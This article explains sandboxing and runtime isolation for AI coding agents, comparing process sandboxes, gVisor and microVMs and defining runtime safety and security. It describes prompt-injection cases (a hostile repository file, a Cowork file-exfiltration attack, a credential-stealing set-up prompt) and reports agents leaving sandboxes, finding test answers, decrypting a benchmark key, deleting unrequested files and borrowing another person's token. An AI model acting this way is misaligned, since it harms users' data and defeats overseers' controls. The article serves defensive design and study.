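# Sandboxing and Runtime Isolation for AI Agents

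## What a sandbox for an AI agent confines

A sandbox for an AI agent is an execution environment that limits what the agent's code and commands can read, change or contact. An agent here is a language model that works in a loop. The model chooses an action, software carries it out, and the model receives the result and chooses again. Developers build sandboxes because agents take actions as well as produce text. A coding agent runs shell commands, edits files, installs software and uses the network, and its user may not be watching.

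The idea of a sandbox comes from operating systems. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) recounts that when time-sharing put several programs on one machine, designers gave each a process with its own memory, mainly for utility, and the separation also improved security. A sandbox in this sense restricts an untrusted program's permissions and resources. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) connects it with the older principles of least privilege and complete mediation (a check on every access) and with software fault isolation, which constrains a program's use of memory. AI researchers also use the word in a different sense, for simulators and supervised trials.

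### How text becomes a command

Pirch and colleagues, following the programmer Simon Willison, define an agent as a large language model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool is a function that the model can invoke by name, such as a web search or a shell command. The harness is the software around the model that offers it tools, executes its tool calls and asks the user for permissions. Writers do not yet use "agent" and "harness" consistently. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, uses both words for the same part of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Externalization in LLM Agents*, prefer to think of an agent as a model operating inside a harness, since the harness determines what the model can access and how it may act.

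In Codex, the harness combines the user's request with standing instructions and a list of tools, and sends them to the model as a prompt. The model produces either a closing message for the user or a tool call. If it produces a tool call, the harness executes it, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. If Mₜ is the list of messages before step t, xₜ is the model's output and rₜ is the tool's result, then Mₜ₊₁ is Mₜ followed by xₜ and rₜ. The loop stops when xₜ contains no tool call or when the harness reaches a maximum number of steps. One request can involve hundreds of calls.

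A call to Codex's shell tool is a short piece of structured text containing a command, a working directory and a time limit. It has no effect until the harness reads it and starts a process on the user's computer. This is an ordinary operating-system process with the rights of whoever started the harness. Wiesen writes in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that by default Codex runs with a real user's permissions and can do everything that user can do.

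So the sandbox confines processes that the harness starts, not the model, which in this case runs on a server elsewhere. Often it doesn't confine all of those processes. Codex's sandbox, according to Bolin, covers only the shell tool that Codex itself provides. Tools that the user adds through MCP servers (programs that offer a model extra functions over a common protocol) must enforce their own limits. *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, from NVIDIA's AI red team, warns of the same gap in other products, where start-up scripts and hooks (commands that run automatically on certain events) often run outside the sandbox.

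A harness that instead reads each command and refuses the bad ones cannot observe a process once it has started, according to NVIDIA. A command to run the tests may look harmless, but it executes whatever code the tests and their packages contain. Limits that the operating system enforces apply to every descendant of the first process. According to OpenAI's documentation for Codex, version control, package managers and test runners therefore all inherit the same boundaries.

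### A repair job with a hostile file

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent on her laptop to fix a failing test and push the result. The agent reads the project's code repository and finds that the test depends on a missing package. It downloads and installs the package, corrects a function, reruns the tests and pushes the changes to a separate branch for her colleagues to review. One file in the repository, contributed by an outsider, contains an instruction for any agent that reads it to find the keys on the machine and send them to a certain address.

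Apart from that file, the job is routine. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* lists nearly the same steps as an example of what agents do for knowledge workers: review a bug report, write and test a fix, push a patch, and call a human for review. But an agent with the developer's full rights can access far more than these steps require.

| Within reach | What the repair needs | What else is there |
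|---|---|---|
| Files | The repository | Other projects, private keys, shell start-up files |
| Processes | The package installer and the test runner | The developer's other programs and local services |
| Network | The package registry and the code host | Every other address on the internet |
| Credentials | Permission to push one branch | Cloud accounts, API tokens, keys to other servers |
| Other people's systems | The shared repository | Company services, and the machines of everyone who later copies the repository |

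The examples in the right-hand column are realistic. NVIDIA observes that developers' machines commonly hold API keys in environment variables, tokens in project files and keys for remote login, and that a sandboxed process often inherits them whether or not the task requires them. Some files in a home directory run automatically when the user next opens a terminal, so an agent that can write to them can run code later, outside the sandbox. A malicious configuration file in the repository can affect every colleague who copies it.

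Least privilege is the principle that a program should have only the access its task requires, which here means the middle column. It is harder to apply to an agent than to a conventional program. Wiesen considered AppContainer, the native Windows sandbox, but rejected it because it suits applications whose needs are known exactly in advance, whereas Codex runs shells, build tools and whatever other programs the task calls for. In the repair job, nobody knew that a package was missing until the agent had opened the test. Whoever writes the rules has to write them before that, and so will tend to allow more access than the task requires.

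### Error, ingenuity and injection

An agent can do damage simply by making a mistake, such as deleting the wrong directory or installing a package whose name resembles the right one. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, a May 2026 account of the company's own agents, associates this kind of failure with less capable models, which are more likely to misread a situation.

According to Anthropic, more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected routes to a goal, often around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. Its staff have seen Claude models leave a sandbox to complete a task, search a project's history for the answers to a coding test, and recognise a benchmark and decrypt its answer key. None of these cases involved an attacker. In the repair job, an agent could make the test pass by weakening it. If the code host refused the push,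 the agent might look for another credential that works. Both would be failures of runtime safety, which concerns unacceptable outcomes whether or not anyone is attacking. The hostile file is also a matter of runtime security, because it involves an adversary.

The file is an example of prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in content that the agent reads, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. This can happen because the loop adds the file's text to the message list as rₜ when the agent opens it, and the model then works from both that text and the developer's request. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* compares this with SQL injection, where an attacker enters a database command where the application expects data, and the database executes it. Developers can properly prevent SQL injection by passing commands and data separately,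 so that the database never interprets data as a command. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, doubts that language models will ever have an equivalent, because a model only predicts the next token, or fragment of text, from all the text so far and has no separate channel for instructions.

He proposes to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a component with high privileges that someone with low privileges exploits. On this view, the designer should assume that the model will sometimes be confused, and that an attacker could then do anything that direct access to the agent's tools would allow. Safeguards outside the model therefore have to limit what the system can do.

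Models have become hard to fool, which somewhat weakens the more pessimistic versions of this argument. Anthropic reports that on a red-teaming benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. An attacker who can plant text in many repositories and revise it is closer to the second case, and Anthropic concludes that defences in the model are not enough on their own.

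Deciding how far to reduce an agent's rights is harder. David C endorses a rule that emerged from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. This rule is severe for the repair job. An outsider wrote one of the files, and outsiders may not push to the repository, so an agent that has read the file may not push either. A person or a separate component has to complete the last step.

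### Two meanings of stronger isolation

Advice to isolate agents more strongly can mean strengthening the isolation boundary or narrowing the access policy. The isolation boundary is the mechanism that separates the sandbox from the host computer, such as a container or a virtual machine, and a stronger boundary is harder to break. The access policy determines which files, network addresses, credentials and privileges are available inside the sandbox. Narrowing it leaves fewer openings that an attacker can use without breaking the boundary.

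A strong boundary protects little if the policy is too permissive. For example, the repair job might run in a virtual machine with its own kernel, the core of an operating system, but for convenience the machine also has access to the developer's home directory, her keys and an open network. The agent can still follow the hostile instruction, read the keys and send them away, because the policy allows each of these steps.

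Anthropic had a milder version of this problem in a shipped product. Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work, ran code in a virtual machine and could contact only approved addresses. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could lead the agent to upload other files from that folder to an attacker's Anthropic account. This didn't require escaping the virtual machine, because Anthropic's own service was on the approved list and the proxy that enforced the list checked only the destination. The service had to be on the list for the product to work. Anthropic has since narrowed what the proxy lets through, and now describes an entry on such a list as a "capability grant", because approving an address allows everything that anyone can do there. The repair job has the same weakness, since a rule that checks only whether the destination is the code host allows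 access to every repository on it, including the attacker's.

A sandbox can also have a sound policy but enforce it weakly. Wiesen's first prototype for Windows blocked network access without approval, a suitably narrow policy, but enforced it largely by changing settings that well-behaved programs consult. A malicious program, or one with its own networking code, could ignore those settings and connect anyway. Wiesen judged the protection to be only advisory, and OpenAI replaced it with firewall rules tied to a separate user account, which required administrator rights during set-up.

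Both properties matter, but practitioners do not rank them equally. NVIDIA's red team calls three controls mandatory, and all three are policies: restrict outgoing network traffic, block writes outside the project folder, and block writes to the agent's configuration files. The team lists a separate kernel only as a recommended measure. It bases this ranking on its experience, not on a published measurement, and addresses indirect prompt injection in particular. The ranking makes sense for that threat because an injected agent can usually do harm through access the policy allows, without having to escape the sandbox.

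The parts of a policy also depend on one another. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) argues that file limits and network limits are each inadequate alone. A compromised agent with open network access can send out private keys, and one with open file access can tamper with files to escape the sandbox and regain network access. By default, Codex lets the agent read files almost anywhere, but restricts writing to the project folder and blocks the internet. The agent can therefore read the developer's keys but can't send them out. That protection is lost when someone opens the network so that the agent can download a package.

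Credentials allow finer control. In the cloud version of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the real credential for the code host never enters the sandbox. A proxy outside the sandbox receives each push, checks that it goes to the configured branch, among other things, and only then attaches the credential. With this setup, the agent in the repair job could finish its work without holding the real credential.

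A stronger boundary can also hinder the agent's work. Wiesen describes Windows Sandbox, Microsoft's disposable virtual machine, as much stronger isolation than AppContainer, but rejected it because Codex has to work on the developer's own files and tools, which the virtual machine does not contain. Connecting the virtual machine to them would have required extra setup, and every such connection is another entry in the access policy.

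### Where the disagreement lies

People who build and study agents disagree about which protection to rely on most. Some would isolate the agent's whole environment and let it act freely inside. Others would use a policy gate, a component outside the model that allows or refuses each action the agent proposes. A third approach is for the agent to share a running session with a person, who can watch and take over. A fourth view is that no sandbox is sufficient, because an agent can do harm through actions the rules permit. The disagreement is largely about three questions that evidence can address: whether sandboxes can contain current agents, how many tasks agents fail because they are confined, and whether human approval adds protection or only interrupts the work.

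## How runtime safety differs from runtime security

A sandbox works if it prevents what its builders wanted it to prevent. Writers on AI agents divide these aims into safety and security, but they draw the line in different places. Runtime safety and runtime security both apply while an agent is working and its actions take effect, rather than during training or pre-release testing.

### Competing definitions

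*A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues, 2025) defines security as protecting an agent system and its assets from adversarial compromise. It lists five properties that an attacker might destroy. In the repair job, confidentiality means the developer's keys stay secret, and integrity means nobody tampers with the code. Availability means her machine and the code host keep working. Authenticity means each party is who it claims to be, and non-repudiation means reliable logs show who did what.

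Ghosh and colleagues treat safety as the wider aim of preventing unacceptable outcomes to people, organisations or society, "whether accidental or adversarial". In one of their examples, which involves no attacker, a user asks an agent to plan the day efficiently, and the agent cancels a doctor's appointment to make more time for work.

Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, distinguish safety from security by intent. They define AI safety as a system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use, and AI security as its resilience against intentional attacks. In their example, Alice sends Bob a message. To detect corruption by noise on the line, she can add a checksum, a short number computed from the text, which Bob recomputes on arrival. A checksum doesn't protect against Eve, who can deliberately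 alter the message and compute a new checksum to match, so Alice then needs a code that depends on a secret key. Both noise and Eve can corrupt the message, but a defence against Eve must also withstand her attempts to get around it.

The definitions conflict when an attack causes harm, such as when the hostile file gets an agent to send away the developer's keys. Ghosh and colleagues count this as both a security failure and a safety harm. Lin and colleagues classify prompt injection under security because the attack is deliberate, yet they call it a safety failure when an attacker hijacks a self-driving car and causes a crash. Their definition does not specify whose intention counts, but since the attacker intended the crash, it can be "unintended" only for the people who built or operate the car.

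An organisation that classifies incidents strictly by cause will leave the stolen keys out of its safety figures, however serious the loss. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024), which Lin and colleagues build on, offers a distinction that doesn't depend on intent. Safety work addresses the undesirable consequences of AI failures, while security work protects particular components, properties or functions of a system, so one event can concern both. Ghosh and colleagues take a similar view. This approach suits a running agent better than classifying by cause, because whoever deploys the agent has to prevent the loss of the keys whatever causes it.

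### The case for treating them together

*Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati et al., 2026) reviews 262 papers on how to validate agent systems and deliberately puts safety and security in one category. It argues that both set the limits within which an agent can act at acceptable risk, and that they interact. For example, an injected instruction that takes over a tool call can create a hazard in a physical process, and a procedure for stopping an agent safely has to work even while someone is trying to defeat it.

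Of the 61 papers in this category, Mirto and colleagues code 23 as functional safety (harm from faults and errors), 29 as adversarial security and 9 as both. So only about 15% of the papers follow the argument for treating safety and security together. The methods also differ. Some functional-safety papers use assurance cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe, or test software together with a physical process, but none of the 29 purely adversarial papers does either. Runtime monitors, which watch an agent at work and can block or contain a violation, are more widely shared. Twelve of the 23 functional-safety papers contribute one, as do 13 of the 29 adversarial papers and 7 of the 9 that cover both.

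These paper counts do not measure how well the methods work, and a single reviewer selected the papers. Mirto and colleagues warn that research on one side does not cover the other, and they do not assume that defences against injection will combine well with procedures for stopping safely. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses two separate categories, "Safety and Robustness" and "Privacy and System Security".

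Ghosh and colleagues go furthest towards merging the terms "safety" and "security", defining them and then using them interchangeably. Their published data suggest a drawback to this, because they contain little about harm that an agent does when nobody is attacking. The data cover 10,796 runs of a research assistant, divided into a security part and a safety part, but only about 400 of the runs were benign, and even the safety part consists mostly of attacks. It makes sense to design the two kinds of protection together, but each still needs its own tests.

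### Four ways the repair can go wrong

The repair job can fail in ways that fall on different sides of these definitions:

- **Mistaken deletion.** The agent misidentifies a folder of the developer's unsaved work as test output and deletes it.
- **Injected theft.** The agent follows the instruction in the hostile file and sends the keys to the attacker.
- **Unrequested change.** The agent repairs the test and then tidies the project, deleting an old settings file that holds the only copy of a password. The access policy allows it to delete files there.
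- **Borrowed credential.** The code host refuses the push. The agent finds a colleague's access token in a log file and pushes with that.

| Case | Ghosh and colleagues | Lin and colleagues | Controls that help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken deletion | Safety | Safety | Limits on writing, snapshots, rollback |
| Injected theft | Security and safety | Security, possibly leading to a safety failure | Limits on egress, no secrets in the sandbox |
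| Unrequested change | Safety | Safety | A clear scope, staged changes, a pause to ask |
| Borrowed credential | Safety, and security only if the agent counts as an adversary | Safety, because nobody intends harm | No secrets in the sandbox, permissions that expire |

Controls that work for one case can be useless for another. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviews 39 papers and covers two systems that could undo the mistaken deletion. DeltaBox saves only the differences between successive environment states and can restore an earlier state within milliseconds. Another system groups an agent's actions into units that it can reverse as a whole, and every rollback reportedly succeeded in its designers' own tests. Neither system would help with the injected theft, because restoring the laptop does not retrieve the keys. Limits on egress,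 meaning network traffic that leaves the sandbox, can stop the theft but cannot bring back a deleted folder.

Some monitors check patterns of behaviour instead. Agent-Sentry, also in Rashidi's review, compares an agent's actions with a baseline from legitimate past runs. Its designers report that on two benchmarks it stopped 94.3% of the injections that would otherwise have succeeded and let 95.1% of benign runs through. A monitor like this might also flag the unrequested deletion, but probably not if agents had often made similar deletions in the runs it learned from.

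The borrowed credential is the hardest case to classify. No outsider has attacked, so under Ghosh and colleagues' definition there has been no adversarial compromise. But the agent has acted under someone else's identity, which breaches authenticity. Ghosh and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an agent negotiating with suppliers impersonates a person without permission, and they label the authorisation failure a security risk. That label requires stretching their definition to cover an agent that breaches protections on its own.

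Lin and colleagues assign misaligned objectives to safety, so the borrowed credential would count as a safety problem under their definition too. However, the safety tool in their analogy is the checksum, which works because noise doesn't adapt to evade it. An agent that searches the machine until it finds a working token is more like Eve. The remedies for this safety problem therefore come from security. One is to keep real credentials out of the sandbox, as Anthropic does in the cloud version of Claude Code. Another is PORTICO, a system in Rashidi's review that gives an agent time-limited permissions and withdraws them as soon as a subtask ends. Builders need controls that withstand a determined search for gaps even when they expect no attacker.

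### Measuring unrequested actions

The unrequested change is the easiest of the four to overlook, because the agent completes the task and breaks no rule. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang et al., 2026) studies how often this happens. The paper defines an action as overeager if the request does not authorise it, explicitly or implicitly, and the action either changes something or reads from a predefined list of sensitive locations, such as private keys or shell history.

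Each test gives an agent an ordinary request that it can complete without overstepping. In one, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains two junk files, two project files and a backup with the only copy of some production credentials. A cautious agent would delete the junk files and ask about the rest. Claude Code, running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 model, deleted all five files.

Qu and colleagues wrote 101 starting scenarios and generated variants of each. They accepted a variant only if a scripted cautious agent set off fewer of its traps than a scripted overeager one, and kept 500 in all. They then tested four products with six models, though not in every combination, in about 7,500 runs. They recorded shell commands, other tool calls and the state of the files before and after each run, then applied fixed rules to decide whether the agent had overstepped. Permission gates were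 off, so the rates cover everything agents attempted, including actions a gate might have blocked in normal use.

The best-known result comes from a separate set of 76 scenarios, each with two versions of the prompt that were identical except that only one stated what the user had authorised. On Claude Code with the model GLM-4.6, removing this statement raised the share of overeager runs from 0.0% (0 of 76) to 17.1% (13 of 76). With Sonnet 4.6 the share rose from 3.9% to 15.8%, and with MiniMax-M2.7 from 3.9% to 21.1%.

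Qu and colleagues interpret this as a problem for benchmarks, because an agent that reads an explicit list of limits can follow it without working out the limits for itself. The result also suggests a simple precaution: telling the agent what it may do. But the effect was much smaller in the 500 scenarios, where the wording, files, distractions and traps also varied. Claude Code with GLM-4.6 overstepped in 14.4% of those runs without any statement of scope and in about 11.8% with an explicit one. A gap of that size could easily be due to chance. Qu and colleagues describe the paired result as an upper bound for a sensitive group of scenarios, so 17.1% is a poor estimate of how often agents overstep in general. Rashidi nevertheless quotes that figure alongside the 500 scenarios, as if it came from them.

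The product made a larger difference than the statement of scope. For the three models that Qu and colleagues ran in all four products, the overeager rates on the 500 scenarios were:

| Product | Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

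Qu and colleagues attribute OpenHands' low rates to its asking before it continues. This is plausible, but the products compared also differ in the instructions and tools they give the model. OpenHands still completed more tasks than Claude Code (74.8% against 69.9%), although it had twice as long for each.

A higher rate of overstepping doesn't always mean more serious damage. Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code overstepped most often but set off 14 of the traps that Qu and colleagues rated critical, while GLM-4.6 in the same product set off 39. The rates are also probably somewhat too high. Two people checked a sample of 50 runs, and their verdict supported only 19 of the 25 that the fixed rules had flagged as overeager. All six false alarms came from one type of scenario, in which the rules wrongly flagged a run when a folder was empty at the end.

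*SNARE* (2026), a follow-up with 10,000 runs across four agents and five models, found overeager behaviour in 19.51% of benign tasks. Its scenarios were designed to elicit such behaviour, so this isn't the rate to expect in daily work either. Both studies still show that agents overstep on harmless requests often enough to matter, even when there is no attacker and the agent stays inside the sandbox.

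### Why access rules miss them

An access rule typically specifies which process may perform which operation on which object, but it doesn't include the user's request. In the tidy-up test, deleting a temporary file and deleting the credentials backup are the same operation in the same folder, so an agent allowed to do one is also allowed to do the other. More generally, Rashidi says the mechanism specifies whether an action is permitted, but not whether a particular use of it matches the user's intent. He finds that none of the access control papers in his collection address unrequested actions of this kind.

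Blocking all deletion would save the backup but make the task impossible. A developer could write a narrower rule that protects the backup by name, but only if she already knew that the file existed and mattered. Permissions that expire after each subtask shorten the time in which an agent can overstep, but they don't help if the agent deletes the backup during the tidy-up.

Access rules still limit the damage, since an agent cannot delete a file that it cannot reach. Within those limits, something has to compare the action with the request. A policy gate can attempt this before each action, or the agent can work on staged changes that take effect only after review. YoloFS, a file system that Rashidi discusses, uses staged changes. Its designers examined 290 public reports of misuse and found that users often had to choose between giving an agent unrestricted access to their files and constantly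 approving its actions. With staged changes, the developer can review the result once, when the work is finished, and see a deleted backup in the list of changes while she can still restore it.

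## The case for isolating the agent's whole environment

An access rule treats wanted and unwanted deletions alike, but it applies no matter how badly the agent has misjudged the request. People who favor isolating the agent's whole environment rely on this. They assume that the model may attempt anything, so they set up the environment to limit the damage from even the worst attempt.

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) states that "the model is not a security boundary". David C similarly advises assuming that a successful injection gives the attacker full use of the agent's tools. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) treats the agent as hostile and fully privileged inside its sandbox, whatever made it hostile. Under these assumptions, the same limits cover mistakes, unexpected detours and injected instructions, so nobody has to predict which will occur.

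An internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026 supports this view. A researcher tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with a prompt that looked like routine set-up instructions but included a step to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Anthropic ran the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent the credentials 24 times. Defences in the model are designed to catch actions that depart from the user's wishes, but here the instruction came from the user, so a model that followed its user more faithfully would have done no better. Blocking the agent's access to either the credentials or the unknown address would have stopped every attempt. The exercise used a single prompt, so its results don't give a general success rate for such attacks.

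Isolation also allows the agent to work unattended if the limits are tight enough. Anthropic publishes a container set-up for Claude Code for this purpose.

### From process sandboxes to virtual machines

A process can compute on its own, but to open a file, start another program or send data it must make a system call, which is a request to the kernel. The kernel controls the whole machine, so an attacker who exploits a flaw in it can gain the same control. The main isolation technologies differ in which kernel receives the agent's system calls.

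In a process sandbox, the agent's commands run as ordinary processes on the host, but the host's kernel blocks some of their requests. On macOS, Claude Code and Codex both use the built-in Seatbelt sandbox. Linux has seccomp, which filters system calls, and Landlock, which restricts access to files. The Linux tool bubblewrap gives a process a restricted view of the machine.

gVisor, an open-source project with a rival approach, objects that the kernel enforcing these rules is also the kernel under attack. Any call that the filter permits still reaches it. A filter also has to fit the program closely to be of much use, because one that suits most programs must expose most of the kernel. This is a real difficulty for coding agents, which run whatever tools the task requires. Prasakis is more cautious about ranking the options. He considers containers weaker than microVMs, but thinks that a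 comparison with Seatbelt depends on the threat model and needs a study of its own.

A container combines several of these kernel features. Namespaces give it its own view of the files, running processes and network. Control groups limit the resources it can use. The example configuration in Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* allows 2 GB of memory, two processor cores and 100 processes, and removes every special Linux privilege. Docker, the most familiar container software, also blocks about 44 system calls by default, but the rest go straight to the host's kernel.

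gVisor inserts a second kernel between the agent's code and the host's. This kernel, the Sentry, runs as an ordinary program, which is why engineers call it a user-space kernel. It reimplements Linux's system calls in Go, a language that rules out most memory errors. When a sandboxed process asks for its own identification number, the Sentry looks the number up in a table that it keeps, and the host's kernel receives no request. When one process waits for data from another, the Sentry may need the host to pause it, so it makes a different and narrower call on its own behalf. A helper process, the Gofer, provides access to files. Sandboxed programs cannot make system calls directly to the host at all, according to gVisor's *Releasing Systrap* (2023).

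A microVM contains a complete guest kernel, usually a slimmed-down Linux, which runs on virtual hardware. The processor separates the guest from the host and passes control to the host only on certain events, which a program called the virtual machine monitor handles. Firecracker, which Amazon uses for its Lambda and Fargate services, is one such monitor. Kata Containers gives virtual machines a container interface, so existing container tools can start them.

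WebAssembly runtimes put the boundary inside a program. WebAssembly is a portable format for compiled code, and a module can use only the functions that its runtime supplies. A module that receives no function for opening files cannot open any. Prasakis places these runtimes in the same class as the Java virtual machine. Only one of the 22 agent sandboxes in his table, Capsule, uses WebAssembly. This is understandable, because the repair job needs a shell, a package installer and a test runner, and someone would have to compile all of them, and everything they start, for the runtime. WebAssembly better suits short programs that an agent writes for a single calculation.

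### Installing the missing package

Suppose an attacker has tampered with the package the repair job needs. The installer connects to the registry, downloads an archive and writes its files to disk. It then runs a setup script from the package, so the attacker's code has all the installer's permissions and can make its own system calls.

In a container, the host's kernel serves all these calls. Namespaces hide the developer's other files and processes from the script, but the same kernel maintains the namespaces. If the script exploits a flaw in the kernel, the attacker controls the laptop. On a shared server, the attacker would control every other container as well.

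Under gVisor, the Sentry handles the system calls. Even the request to start the script stays inside the Sentry, which is not allowed to ask the host's kernel to start programs. A script that exploits a flaw in the Sentry gains control of a process with very few rights. To reach the laptop, the attacker must also exploit a flaw in the host's kernel, using only the few calls the Sentry is allowed to make. The Sentry and the host's kernel share no code, so the same flaw is unlikely to exist in both.

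In a microVM, the guest kernel handles the agent's system calls. An attacker who exploits a flaw in that kernel gains control of the whole virtual machine, including any folder the developer has shared with it. To reach the rest of the laptop, the attacker must also find a flaw in the virtual machine monitor or in the software that emulates hardware devices. Firecracker emulates very few devices, which leaves less code to attack.

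It isn't obvious whether gVisor or a microVM is safer. gVisor's own documentation calls virtual machines "the gold standard of workload isolation", while Anthropic's guide warns that they are not automatically more secure than gVisor, because their security depends heavily on the monitor and the device emulation. Anthropic uses gVisor for code that Claude runs in its chat product and virtual machines for Cowork. It reports that both have been dependable and that the failure was in a proxy its own engineers wrote. This is one company's experience, but it suggests that the choice between gVisor and a microVM matters less than what the builder adds around them.

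None of these boundaries helps if the access policy lets the script read a key and send it away. According to gVisor's documentation, an attacker who takes over a sandboxed program gets whatever access the sandbox already had. Neither gVisor nor virtual machines defend against side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from the processor's behaviour.

### Start-up, speed and compatibility

Anthropic's *Sandboxing* describes the slowdown from a process sandbox as minimal, with some file operations slightly slower. Some tools, including Docker and the file-watching program watchman, don't work inside the sandbox, so users have to run them outside it or do without.

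How much gVisor slows a program depends heavily on what the program does. According to Anthropic's deployment guide, pure computation runs at nearly full speed, simple system calls take about twice as long, and programs that constantly open and close files can run 10 to 200 times slower. The guide gives no test conditions for these figures, and the last range is too wide to plan with. It still matters for coding agents, because installing a package can mean writing thousands of small files. gVisor can intercept system calls in two ways, and its *Platform Guide* recommends one for physical machines and the other, systrap, for use inside a virtual machine. By the project's own account, its use of Go also often adds overhead.

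Anthropic's guide lists a start-up time under 125 milliseconds and a memory overhead below 5 MiB for Firecracker. Yet the same guide rates the performance overhead of virtual machines as "High" and that of gVisor as only "Medium/High". These figures and ratings are compatible if most of the overhead comes after start-up. The 5 MiB excludes the memory the guest itself uses, and gVisor's documentation notes that a virtual machine must reserve its resources in advance, whereas a gVisor sandbox can take and release them as it runs. A developer with one agent on a laptop may hardly notice this difference, but a company that runs thousands of mostly idle sandboxes will.

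MicroVMs run real Linux, so compatibility is less of a problem for them than for gVisor, where programs can use only the kernel features that the project has reimplemented. To show that agents can still run in gVisor, Perot and Chen (2026), in *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)*, ran three open-source agents in separate gVisor sandboxes, along with Chrome, the language models themselves and Docker. Docker needed two extra networking permissions, and one group of containers needed fixed network addresses because the usual way of looking up names did not work with gVisor's networking. The post appeared on gVisor's own site and contains no timings, so it shows that such a system can work but gives little evidence of how well.

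Isolation can also make a product harder to operate. In the first version of Cowork, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, so Cowork was unusable whenever the machine failed to start. Corporate customers also complained that their security software, which monitors employees' computers for suspicious behaviour, could not inspect activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

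Many developers seem to use no sandbox. Prasakis surveyed 68 users of coding agents and found that 26 currently ran a sandbox and 35 never had. Among the 33 current and former sandbox users, eight had trouble with networking, eight disliked setting up their tools again, and seven found it hard or slow to share files with the sandbox. Prasakis recruited respondents through his own contacts and university forums, and a third of them worked in security. He treats the results as anecdotal. These figures don't cover tasks that an agent fails because it is confined.

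### The access policy around the boundary

NVIDIA's red team adds six recommended controls to its three mandatory ones. Here is what each would do in the repair job.

| NVIDIA's control | Status | Effect in the repair job |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict egress | Mandatory | The set-up script cannot contact an unlisted address |
| Block writes outside the workspace | Mandatory | The script cannot alter the shell's start-up files |
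| Block writes to configuration files | Mandatory | The script cannot plant a hook that later runs outside the sandbox |
| Block reads outside the workspace | Recommended | The agent cannot find the developer's private keys |
| Sandbox the whole editor and everything it starts | Recommended | Hooks and MCP start-up scripts stay confined too |
| Separate the sandbox's kernel from the host's | Recommended | A kernel flaw does not directly expose the laptop |
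| Ask again for every exception | Recommended | Approving one connection does not approve the next |
| Inject secrets from outside | Recommended | The agent can push without holding the token |
| Limit the sandbox's lifetime | Recommended | Code and secrets from old jobs do not accumulate |

NVIDIA also ranks rules by who may override them. An organisation should forbid access to critical files, and no user should be able to override that rule, even by approving the action. The agent may read and write freely in its workspace, except for configuration files, and may perform a short list of other operations its tools need. A person decides on everything else case by case.

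The strictest egress control gives the sandbox no network connection. In Anthropic's example, a container has only a local channel to a proxy on the host. The proxy checks each destination against a list of approved addresses, blocks any that aren't on it, and keeps a log. A microVM can use a virtual socket as the channel. For the repair job, the list would contain the package registry and the code host. OpenAI says that when its own staff use Codex, it may contact expected destinations, may not contact some others, and must ask about unfamiliar ones.

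An ordinary proxy can read only the host name that the program supplies, because the rest of the traffic is encrypted. A program that misstates the name may reach a host that isn't on the list. A stricter proxy decrypts and inspects the traffic, but this requires installing its certificate in the sandbox. Some programs also ignore proxy settings. NVIDIA recommends limiting name lookups to trusted servers as well, because a lookup can carry data out of the sandbox.

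Perot and Chen's demonstration includes a small example of why egress needs its own control. One of their agents, OpenClaw, took a screenshot of gVisor's website, but its interface could not display the picture, so the agent uploaded it to a public image-hosting service and replied with the link. Perot and Chen tell this as an amusing detail, and the website was already public. If the screen had shown a confidential document, the upload would have leaked it, and gVisor's second kernel would not have prevented that.

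File rules can allow some kinds of access and block others. A read-only mount lets an agent study code without changing it, although the agent can still read any passwords in the code. Cowork has a mode that lets the agent read and write files but not delete them. This would have prevented the mistaken deletion in the repair job, though not necessarily an overwrite. An overlay holds the agent's changes in a separate layer for review, much as YoloFS does.

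Configuration files need protection even inside the workspace, because the harness may act on them outside the sandbox. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported three flaws in Claude Code that involved code running before the user had consented to anything. In the simplest case, Claude Code executed a hook from a downloaded repository's settings file before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Claude Code now waits for consent before it reads such files. An agent that can write to them creates the same danger for the next session. Codex keeps its own settings folder and the project's version-control folder read-only, according to Mintlify, a documentation host. Anthropic's sandbox runtime, a separate package that can confine the whole of Claude Code, also blocks writes to several such files. On Linux, however, it determines which files to protect when it starts,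 so it doesn't cover those in a repository that the agent creates later.

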